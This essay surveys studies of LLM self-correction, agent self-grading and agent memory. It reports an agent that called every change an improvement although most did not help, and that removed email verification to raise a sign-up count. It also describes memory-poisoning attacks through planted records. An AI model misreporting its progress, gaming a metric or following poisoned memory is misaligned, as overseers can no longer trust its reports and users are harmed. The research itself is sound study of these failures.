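A model can fail to correct itself because it doesn't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one, the model drops "hypochlorite" at step 4 while sorting four words alphabetically.

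GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9 percent of cases. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. When models were asked about each step separately, with more chances to report a mistake, they more often reported one in solutions that had none.

When Tyen and colleagues told the model where the mistake was and let it continue from there, results improved on all five tasks, and few correct answers changed. The main obstacle therefore seemed to be finding the error rather than fixing it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) later found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they had a reference solution.

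Small models also have trouble explaining errors. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked for a hint that didn't reveal the answer. Each model then retried the problem with its own hint, and accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and many of them repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated statements. The same pattern appeared in a manual check of 100 problems of similar difficulty, which suggests it may not be due only to harder problems getting longer hints.

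### A comparison with people

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same tasks and instructions, with two passes at each task. On the second pass, participants saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. One task was to match a mathematics answer to the line of reasoning behind it, from four options. Another was to estimate a film review's star rating. The table gives accuracy for the mathematics task and mean squared error (lower is better) for the rating task.

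| | Reasoning, first → second pass | Film ratings, first → second pass |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 83.0% → 88.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 1.79 → 1.94 |

People improved on both tasks, but all five models in the main study got worse at rating films, and their accuracy on the reasoning task hardly changed. Later models did no better. On the reasoning task, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

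Part of the loss of accuracy in the film ratings came from the instructions, which presented the earlier answer as another person's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and still lost accuracy, but less of it.

The researchers ran each model ten times with its first answer in view and ten times without it, to test whether reflection did anything that a fresh attempt wouldn't. On the reasoning task, four of the five models scored about the same either way, and Claude did worse with its first answer in view. The paper's table shows a significant gain from reflection on a third task, about the order of events, where Claude scored 54.8 percent with reflection and 53.0 percent without, although the paper reports no significant gain on any task.

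Tao and colleagues describe the results in terms of information. If a model gives the correct answer with probability $p_1$ on the first pass and $p_2$ on the second, the gain in bits is

$$\Delta I = \log_2 \frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

They argue that this gain can't be positive without outside information. That can't be true of revision in general, because the crowdworkers in the study improved without any. A second look can help anyone who didn't make full use of the question the first time, and the crowdworkers may have skimmed it. The narrower finding that these models made little use of a second look still stands.

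The models showed some ability to detect their errors. On the reasoning task, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But most of their answers were right to begin with, and changing a wrong answer doesn't always correct it. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and changes 5 percent of the right ones and 25 percent of the wrong ones. It spoils four right answers and changes five wrong ones. If a third of those five changes are correct, it fixes fewer than two answers and ends up with a lower score.

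In a further experiment, the program indicated whether the model's answer was right, without revealing the correct choice. All five models were 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate than when they reflected without this feedback. Much of the gain came from models keeping answers that were already right. After being told an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct one 41 percent of the time and Claude 37 percent. GPT-4o did so 33 percent of the time, the same as guessing among the three remaining choices, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B did so 17 percent of the time.

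These results suggest that models can't always fix an error once someone points it out. Tyen and colleagues told models exactly which reasoning step was wrong, which is much more useful than telling them only "incorrect".

### Agents that grade their own progress

A long-running agent must repeatedly decide whether its last change helped. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. A simulator outside the agent's reach calculated how many users would sign up with each version of the site. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, testing each in three runs of six changes.

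| Who decides | Average sign-ups at best | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that each of its 54 changes was an improvement, but 56 percent of them did not raise sign-ups. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and other features that web designers often recommend, and sign-ups fell to 91, yet it recorded six improvements in a row.

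The stronger model was more critical, but its judgments were still poor. The published rates imply that it accepted four of ten useless or harmful changes and five of eight helpful ones, a difference that could be chance with so few cases. The model could determine how each change affected the length of the page or the number of steps, but not how the simulated users would react.

The stronger model did much better when it could tell from the files whether the agent had succeeded. In a second task, the page had to meet five stated requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. Half of the changes the agent accepted on its own were useless, but the stronger model accepted no useless changes. In the glob upgrade, such a model could also check whether a file still contained the old function call.

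Park and Choi also tested whether the agent benefited from seeing the number of sign-ups. It did almost as well when it learned only whether the program had kept the change, ending with 110 sign-ups on average. This suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes. The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on rules the researchers wrote for the simulated users. A judge that knew more about real customers might do better on a real site.

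### How good are the reflections themselves?

A rising success rate doesn't show whether the agent understood its mistake. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests that understanding with 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventure games, household tasks and planning a group trip. Two models marked the serious failures in each attempt, and human experts settled their disagreements. The model being tested must identify whether anything went wrong, at which steps, and why.

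GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B recognised that something could have gone better in about 94 percent of attempts. The attempts contained roughly two to four serious failures each, so "yes" was usually the right answer and the high score is less impressive. The other questions were much harder. Even when the test supplied the correct steps, GPT-4.1 named the right type of failure only 56 percent of the time and Qwen 45 percent. Each model got everything right in fewer than 30 percent of attempts.

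BenchTrace also tests whether an agent avoids a failure it has seen before. The agent learns from a recorded failure, and sometimes from several other attempts, then takes over a new attempt just before a similar failure would occur. Reflexion made little difference. With Qwen3-32B, the share of failures avoided rose from 15.4 to 16.1 percent on ALFWorld and from 30.1 to 31.9 percent on the text adventures, but fell from 57.8 to 53.7 percent on web shopping. This test is harder than the one from 2023, in which the agent retried the same household task straight after reflecting on it.

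Better reflection seemed to help agents avoid failures. For single-step failures, agents whose model had answered all three questions correctly avoided the failure 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for the rest. The published figures also imply that when the model found the right steps but misunderstood the cause, the agent avoided the failure only about 21 percent of the time. A confident lesson about the wrong cause may do more harm than a vague one. But some failures are probably both easier to explain and easier to avoid, so better reflection can't account for the whole difference.

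Forcing a model to choose from a list of causes doesn't necessarily improve its diagnosis. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B pick one of five types of error after each failed answer to a HotpotQA question. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, the model chose the answer's format as the error. For 58 questions, it repeated that diagnosis on every try. Accuracy was 38 percent, compared with 50 percent for free-form reflection, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p \approx 0.059$). The comparison may also favour free-form reflection, because Zhou included 55 questions that free-form reflection had already solved on a later try.

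### Training models to reflect

Most of these studies only prompt a model to reflect. Training can also reward a model for reflections that lead to success, as LOONGREFLECT did for search agents. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection and tries again. If the second try succeeds, the training rewards the words of the reflection but not those of the answer. The method needs an automatic check for success, such as whether an equation gives the required number.

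The gains were large for small models. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 10.2 percent of problems within two tries before training and 45.0 percent afterwards. On a test of calling software functions, a trained model with 7 billion weights scored 77.3 percent in two tries, slightly more than a 72-billion-weight model from the same family without this training.

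Much of the improvement came on the first try, before the models had reflected. Across the six models trained on Countdown, average first-try success rose from about 15 to 27 percent. The added gain from reflecting and trying again grew less, from 4.8 to 8.6 points, and on function calling it grew only from 3.5 to 4.7. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improves a model's reasoning in general. The second-try scores also include whatever the models would have gained by trying again without reflecting. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't learn to correct itself on function calling.

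In longer tasks, an agent also needs to judge its progress before it finishes. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, first asked agents to estimate their progress at each step on WebShop. This lowered the success rate from 57.4 to 53.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8 to 36.3 percent for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent treated an available colour as already selected and estimated its progress at 80 percent.

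The estimates became more useful when the agent could see example attempts that the same model had scored after learning how each one ended. Success rates rose to 59.6 and 47.3 percent. When the examples had random scores, the rates were 57.8 and 45.3 percent, so part of the gain came from seeing the attempts, regardless of their scores.

Ma and colleagues built this hindsight into a training method called RePro. The agent estimates its progress at each step while it works. Once the attempt is over and it knows the result, it scores every step again. If $p_t$ is the later estimate for step $t$, from 0 to 1, the training adds a reward of

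$$r_p(t) = \beta(p_{t+1} - p_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. Over a whole attempt these rewards add up to $\beta(p_T - p_1)$, where $T$ is the last step, so an agent can't earn more by moving back and forth. The main effect is to show which steps brought the agent closer to its goal. The agent also earns a reward when its estimates during the task agree with its later ones, along with the usual reward for success.

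On WebShop, RePro raised the success rates of three Qwen2.5 models by 5.8 to 11.6 points compared with similar training that only asked for progress estimates. Removing the hindsight scores while keeping the same initial examples lowered the best results by 4.7 to 6.6 points. On ALFWorld, however, a 7-billion-parameter model did just as well with a much simpler change that penalised badly formatted estimates.

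It is less clear whether RePro's agents became better at judging their progress while working. In the paper, their scores separated successful attempts from failed ones much better than the ordinary agent's did. But in this comparison, RePro's agents gave their scores after the attempt, when they already knew the result.

### Comparing sources of feedback

A fair test of reflection has to account for the extra computation it uses. One alternative to reflection is self-consistency, in which a program asks the model the same question several times, without feedback, and takes the most common answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of the model criticised one another's answers.

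| Feedback | Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: nine answers and a vote | Huang, Chen and colleagues | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 76.7% → 88.2% |
| Same model: two rounds of review | Huang, Chen and colleagues | GSM8K, later GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% |
| Copies of the model: debate with nine answers | Huang, Chen and colleagues | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 76.7% → 83.0% |
| Stronger model: judging each change | Park and Choi | Website sign-ups | 86.7, against 76.7 with self-grading |
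| Environment: measured results | Park and Choi | Website sign-ups | 113.0, against 76.7 with self-grading |
| Correctness check: right or wrong | Tao and colleagues | Reasoning, GPT-4o | 80.1% → 86.5% |

Voting beat debate when both used the same number of answers, so the benefit of debate probably came from having several answers rather than from the criticism. Voting is harder to use in a long task because the agent can't always repeat an action, such as sending an email, and two good attempts may look quite different.

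Another model is most useful when it can supply information the first one lacks. In Tao and colleagues' reasoning test, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved the answers of most other models. GPT-4o's answers improved when it was given DeepSeek-R1's, but only in the first round of revision, and DeepSeek-R1's answers did not improve when it was given GPT-4o's. A model judge can also be wrong often, as ReasoningBank's judge was on more than a quarter of its shopping tasks.

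Tests and measurements from the environment gave the most consistent gains, but they only help with what they measure. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent once removed the step that asked users to confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose, and the simulator counted this as progress. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and the owner of a real website might well have preferred that decision.

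## Why can more experience make an agent worse?

More experience can hurt an agent in two ways. Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve, so one wrong record can produce others. And when a model keeps rewriting its records as general lessons, the lessons can become wrong even if every record was right. In studies from 2026, agents that saved all their work did worse than agents with a small, fixed set of correct examples, and GPT-5.4 failed puzzles that it had solved before it repeatedly updated its memory from their correct solutions.

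### Agents repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple memory store in which each record pairs a past task with the agent's output. The program adds and deletes records but never rewrites them. For each new task, it shows the model the most similar past tasks and their outputs as examples.

The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If the program saves the new output too, the store then holds two wrong records. They call this error propagation. Suppose an agent finishes a glob upgrade without correcting the calls in the test files, and the program saves the attempt as a success.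 On the next upgrade, the agent copies that attempt and skips the test files again.

Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so similar outputs don't prove that the agent is copying. Two cars in almost the same position should follow almost the same path, whatever the agent has in memory. An earlier version of the paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), includes a better test with AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers let it retrieve the same examples but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. Scores with the original and corrected paths differed immediately, and the gap kept growing when the program saved every output. Errors in the stored paths were therefore causing errors in the paths the agent planned.

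### What the program should save

Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for adding records to memory. Their agents included AgentDriver; EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about hospital records; and an agent that labels network traffic by type of attack. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also showed experience-following.

Every agent began with 100 to 180 records. In the fixed version the program never added any. In the strictest version it added only outputs that agreed with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, reproduces these success rates from the final paper:

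| What the program adds | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Every output | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Outputs that GPT-4o-mini accepts | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Outputs that GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Outputs that a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Outputs that match the correct answer | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

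All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and they did best with strict selection. With looser selection, the results depended on the task. EHRAgent gained almost 10 points from a crude judge, so extra examples helped that agent even when some were wrong. AgentDriver needed a better judge before new records helped at all.

The specially trained judge learned from only 300 examples marked right or wrong. Ida questions whether this takes so little work, since someone has to produce examples for every new kind of task, and some tasks have no clear right answer.

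A fourth agent predicted the output of a hidden linear function, so the researchers could control the quality of its records exactly. When the program accepted predictions within 1.6 of the right answer, the agent succeeded 63.2 percent of the time, less than the 67.5 percent it achieved with a fixed store. With a limit of 1.0, it succeeded 71.0 percent of the time.

A small calculation shows why even an imperfect filter helps. Let $w$ be the share of wrong records, $f$ the chance that the agent copies the record it retrieves, and $e$ its error rate when it works without copying. Its overall error rate is

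$$E = fw + (1-f)e.$$

With $f = 0.7$ and $e = 0.3$, an agent with a store of correct records makes errors on 9 percent of tasks. If the program saves every output, those errors enter the store, and the error rate climbs towards 30 percent. If a judge catches half of the wrong outputs and passes all the right ones, the rate settles at about 14 percent.

In this simple model, copying can at most cancel the advantage of a clean store, so it never makes the agent worse than it would be without memory. The agent does worse than that only if memory leads it to make mistakes it would otherwise have avoided, for example by copying an output that was right for its original task but is wrong for the new one. Xiong and colleagues found such records, which pass the judge and then mislead the agent, and call the problem misaligned experience replay.

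The judge may miss the same errors as the agent. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* describes agents that use one model to carry out a task, summarise it and decide what to remember. Such an agent can store a wrong but self-consistent attempt as a success. Ida suspects a loop of this sort in Xiong's results, in which the model accepts the outputs it prefers, copies them and then accepts the copies. Outputs followed stored records more closely when a model did the judging than when the program checked for the correct answer.

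### Deleting records that lead to failures

Since an agent tends to follow a retrieved record, the result of the new task gives some evidence about the record's quality. Xiong and colleagues use this evidence to clean the store. After $k$ retrievals, with $k$ above a set minimum, the program deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Phi_m \le \beta,$$

where $\Phi_m$ is the judge's score for the $m$-th task that used it and $\beta$ is a threshold.

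When the judge had the correct answers, this rule raised EHRAgent's success rate from 38.7 to 42.1 percent and the network agent's from 85.4 to 89.6 percent. AgentDriver gained less than a point, and the agent with the linear function lost about one. Another rule deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved. Using both rules shrank the stores by up to 80 percent while keeping performance roughly the same. In the 2025 version, EHRAgent's store fell from 1,012 records to 248, and its accuracy rose by 4 points.

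With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, deleting records according to later results lowered the network agent's accuracy in the 2025 version from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. A failed task is also weak evidence against any single record. EHRAgent retrieves four at a time, so one bad example can lower the scores of three good ones. A record that fails now may also be useful again later. *Closing the Feedback Loop* describes this dilemma for agents in changing conditions. An agent that keeps everything has contradictory rules in its context, but one that discards whatever fails has nothing to guide it when the old conditions return.

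An attacker can exploit the same tendency. If an agent saves material from web pages, emails or other people's requests, the attacker can plant a record that looks like a useful past success but contains a false answer or a harmful instruction. The record has no effect until the agent retrieves it for a similar task, perhaps weeks later. The agent may then follow it and save the result as its own experience, so deleting the original no longer removes the problem. Wizwand's *Memory Poisoning Attack*, a table of published results, lists hit rates above 90 percent on three tests of agents that use tools. Recording each entry's source, and which earlier entries the agent was reading when it produced a new one, would at least make the copies possible to find.

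### Failing puzzles with the solutions in hand

In these experiments, the harm came from records that were wrong or unsuited to the new task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* starts with correct records and has a model repeatedly turn them into lessons.

Its main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The model receives pairs of input and output grids and must write a Python function that turns each input into its output. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for picking objects, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame, with one of seven changes to those objects, such as recolouring them or hollowing them out. The paper calls the picking rules families. The researchers generated the puzzles themselves, so they know every solution and can tell when a lesson mixes up two families.

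In one experiment, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory ten times, updating its memory after each puzzle with the correct solution in view. It then solved only 10 of the 19. The paper's main text gives its accuracy as 54 percent in one place and 52.6 percent in another. The abstract says the model fails on 54 percent, which is inconsistent with both accuracy figures and is probably a mistake. When GPT-5.4 instead built its memory from all 19 solutions in one update, it solved at least 18.

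Comparing against the starting score of 100 percent overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another try. Over ten repeats, accuracy averaged 55.8 percent with step-by-step updating and 70.0 percent with a single update. The 14-point gap is a fairer measure of how much repeated updating lowers accuracy.

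A larger repeat used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory:

| GPT-5.4, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, the average had hardly changed, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. For the average to stay at 55 percent, the model must have solved the other 22 about 83 percent of the time. So the memory had probably made many puzzles easier while stopping the model from solving others, a change that the average alone would not show.

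### What repeated updating does

Other tests in the paper show the same advantage for a single update. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, memory built in small batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than memory built from the same trajectories all at once. Batches that mixed task types did more damage than batches of one type. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores rose for about 20 steps and then fell through step 100, in some cases below the score without memory.

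In another ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4 wrote a good memory and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then kept updating it. Performance declined for all three models that used the updated memory. This result is less informative because a different model took over the updates, and a weak model might spoil good notes in a single update.

The researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change while it updated its memory after each of 400 puzzles, to find out which part of the process lowers performance. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles. Without memory, it averaged 38.6 percent.

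| Method of updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model may rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| The model only adds lessons and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| The model adds and deletes lessons but cannot rewrite them | 64.0% |
| The model only adds lessons and cannot see the old ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons: the program keeps the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

The influence of early mistakes on later lessons seems to do more harm than rewriting, at least when the model updates after every puzzle, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation of the rewriting version over ten runs. Hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20 points. When the model updated after every eight puzzles, making 50 updates instead of 400, hiding the old lessons slightly lowered accuracy in most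 of the comparisons. It also made the store almost five times as large, because the model could no longer avoid repeating itself.

The cause of the last gap in the table, from 70.0 to 76.6, is also open to question. The whole difference may come from working code, which the model can copy from the raw trajectories but not from the prose lessons. The researchers instead attribute the gap to information that the model loses when it first turns a solution into a lesson, but raw trajectories written in ordinary language scored 70.4, practically the same as the best set of lessons.

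### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

A model can group the wrong experiences together. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to write a lesson from a puzzle whose solution keeps only the objects inside a frame. The lesson also included steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and marking the centre of its twin. Those steps came from two other families of puzzles, and no puzzle in the set required the combination. The model could tell the families apart given enough time. When it was free to keep raw examples, it eventually held some from all six families, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. A model that must write a lesson every eight examples has to generalise long before that.

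A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, one run's memory contained a single entry: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out what remains. The entry did not say that it applied only to puzzles with that rule. The researchers then gave the model a puzzle whose solution was to erase every object of one colour. The model solved it in eight lines of code without the memory, but with the memory it treated the objects of that colour as frames and returned an empty grid, failing all ten tests.

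Even a correctly grouped lesson can be too narrow if the practice tasks are too similar. An agent that upgrades five projects from glob 8 to glob 10 might conclude that an upgrade means replacing `glob.sync` with `globSync`. That works on a sixth project making the same upgrade but fails on any other library. A more useful lesson would be to read the list of changes first. When the researchers repeatedly trained the memory on one family of puzzles, accuracy held steady on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

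Failed attempts also led GPT-5.4 to store a false rule in memory. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed it its failures along with its successes, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Two of the five entries in the final memory described a rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, but no such puzzles existed. GPT-5.4 had mistaken a recurring error in its failed code for a deliberate rule. ReasoningBank's lessons from failures were warnings, whereas this memory presented the error as a strategy.

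Some bad lessons are easy to spot and remove. In WebShop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

The harm also depends on how much the model relies on its memory. The researchers used an automatic method to search for a better prompt for GPT-5.4 after its memory had deteriorated. The best prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. With this prompt and the same faulty memory, accuracy rose from 47.9 to 66.3 percent.

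### Raw records as a control

A system that writes lessons from past trajectories should at least perform better than one that uses the trajectories directly. The paper therefore compares ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet with a store that keeps trajectories and places them in the context. The store may shorten individual trajectories but never merges them.

On WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini with Agent Workflow Memory succeeded in 64 percent of 50 test episodes after learning from 8 examples, but in only 20 percent after learning from 128, the same as without memory. Its performance did not decline this way when it used raw trajectories from the same experience.

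The comparison on ALFWorld has four repeats per model:

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All trajectories | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

All three lesson-writing systems helped the stronger model, though much less than the trajectories did. With GPT-5-mini, two of them did slightly worse than using no memory.

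Across ALFWorld and AppWorld, the paper reports 28 results for lesson-writing systems, and in 26 of them at least one version of the trajectory store did better. This count somewhat favours trajectories, because the paper includes six versions of the store, giving it six chances to do better each time. But even against the single version that keeps every trajectory, lesson-writing systems won only 3 of the 28 comparisons.

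The Decoder's *Stanford researchers find AI agents improve when guided by past successes* reports a similar benefit from carefully chosen raw records. An agent given these records did as well in one attempt as the baseline system did in three or four.

These results are compatible with Xiong's, where a store of unedited outputs made agents worse, because the records differed. Xiong's program saved every output, right or wrong, while the puzzle trajectories contained correct solutions and much of the ALFWorld experience came from successful attempts. Keeping records in their original form avoids the damage from rewriting but doesn't correct errors they already contain.

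### When agents control their own memory

A capable agent might manage its memory more sensibly than the systems in these comparisons, which follow fixed procedures. A test of this on ARC-AGI Stream used OpenCode, a general coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory. Each model used its highest reasoning setting, and each score covers 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
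|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The paper reports that every model fell to or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its own. At its best, GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle with memory than without it, and it ended up solving five fewer.

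Measuring decline from the best score exaggerates it, because scores vary by chance and the last one would usually be lower than the highest even if the model's true accuracy never changed. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why GLM and DeepSeek each lost 11 puzzles from their peaks, but it could partly explain a loss of five or six. Repeated runs would help to show whether it does.

The same caution applies to a broader test of seven memory systems, each run with up to two models and three benchmarks. Every system fell from its best score in at least one setting, by as much as 50 points for ACE with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld. But with Claude Sonnet 5 on WebShop, five of the seven declined by less than 4 points, and one, LangMem, did not decline.

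When the researchers let models choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating examples, the models filled the space for raw examples and wrote few lessons. The raw examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The abstract reports that these agents were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate, but a ten-run table in the appendix shows mixed results. When GPT-5.4 updated after every puzzle, agents with free choice scored 49.0 percent and those forced to consolidate scored 43.2 percent. With free choice, the agents did worse in batches of eight (39.8 to 47.8 percent) and batches of 32 (55.4 to 59.0 percent). The tests in the abstract and appendix may differ in whether the model could read its raw examples while solving new puzzles. These results don't establish that agents will reliably choose well.

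### The case for consolidation

Lessons sometimes worked better than trajectories. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B completed 76 percent of tasks with ACE when ACE learned from correct labels, compared with 73 percent with all the trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 percent with a version of ACE that had no labels, compared with 66 percent with all the trajectories and 70 percent with the best selection of them. But even when ACE learned from correct labels, Haiku completed only 60 percent, and GPT-5-mini completed 10 percent, less than the 14 percent it completed without memory.

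Raw records also take up a lot of space. In a test of long contexts, 400 puzzles with their solutions took about 250,000 tokens, and 1,200 took about 733,000. At that rate, roughly 1,600 puzzles would fill a context window of a million tokens. Far fewer agent trajectories would fit, since one with several hundred steps is much longer than a puzzle. The extra examples didn't improve results either. GPT-5.5 solved 61.0 percent of test puzzles with 400 examples in context and 59.2 percent with 1,200. Retrieving only a few relevant trajectories saves space, but those few may not show a pattern that appears only across many.

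Consolidating less often reduces the damage. When GPT-5.4 had to update its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one, its final accuracy rose from 43.2 to 59.0 percent. Deleting lessons without rewriting the others also helped. Both changes are easy to combine with an archive of raw trajectories outside the context. The program could then periodically rebuild its lessons from the original evidence, as in the single-update tests, instead of basing each new version on the last. This takes more computation because the model has to reread the archive each time, and beyond a certain archive size it would have to read it in parts.

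## Do agents act on the lessons they retrieve?

Agents tend to rely more on records of past attempts than on the short lessons a model draws from them. When researchers scrambled or replaced an agent's lessons, its success rate often barely changed. In another study, an agent loaded stored skills on nearly every repeated puzzle, but this brought no measurable savings because the skills held general advice. It saved a good deal once it kept a working program for each puzzle.

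### Tampering with stored experience

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao and colleagues changed the experience an agent received and measured the effect on its results. They were testing what they call experience faithfulness, which is how far an agent's behaviour depends causally on the content of its experience. An agent that behaves the same after the content changes was not using that content.

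They tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, along with G-Memory, a store for groups of agents that work together. The tests covered 13 models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics, household tasks and websites. The changes differed for raw and condensed experience:

| Change | Trajectories (raw) | Lessons (condensed) |
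|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the content | Keep the heading, delete the content |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Alter key parts, such as the actions named |
| Irrelevant | Substitute trajectories from unrelated tasks | Substitute generic text unrelated to the task |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute meaningless symbols |

In the glob upgrade, a shuffled trajectory might show the agent running the tests before installing the new library. A corrupted lesson might be to search the licence file for old function calls. The researchers also ran versions that left out the whole section, including its heading.

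ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give the agent both past trajectories and lessons. Removing the trajectories, emptying them or replacing them with unrelated ones sharply lowered success on most tasks. Corrupting, replacing or deleting the lessons made almost no difference. The trajectory results match ExpeL's original tests, in which random trajectories barely helped on household tasks.

Success rose with size across six Qwen3 models, but all six remained much more sensitive to changes in trajectories than to changes in lessons. This was true even though the model writes its own lessons in ExpeL, where a stronger model should write better ones.

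The main exceptions were tests of knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam questions, trajectories and lessons had about the same influence. On questions that combine facts from several documents, neither had much influence. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with its experience intact and 63 to 65 under each of the seven changes to that experience. On Musique, it answered 48 of 100 correctly with its experience intact and 43 to 47 with it altered. With only 100 questions per test, chance could produce differences of this size.

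These experiments mostly measure how often agents succeed, which is an imperfect measure of how they behave. An agent can take different steps and still succeed equally often, or its gains on some tasks can be offset by losses on others, as probably happened with GPT-5.4 after one pass of updates to its puzzle memory. A flat success rate therefore shows that the content of the lessons brought no overall benefit, but it does not prove that the agent ignored them.

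### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague or poorly suited to the current task. To examine this, they collected web tasks that ReasoningBank's agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups. In the first group, the agent drifted towards a goal that the lesson implied but the user had not asked for. In the second, it relied on an outdated assumption about the page's layout. In the third, it concluded without checking that an item existed or an action had worked.

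Distraction from the user's goal accounted for 61 to 87 percent of these failures with two Qwen3 models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, distraction was the largest group on the shopping site, at 45 percent, but premature conclusions made up half of the failures on the map site.

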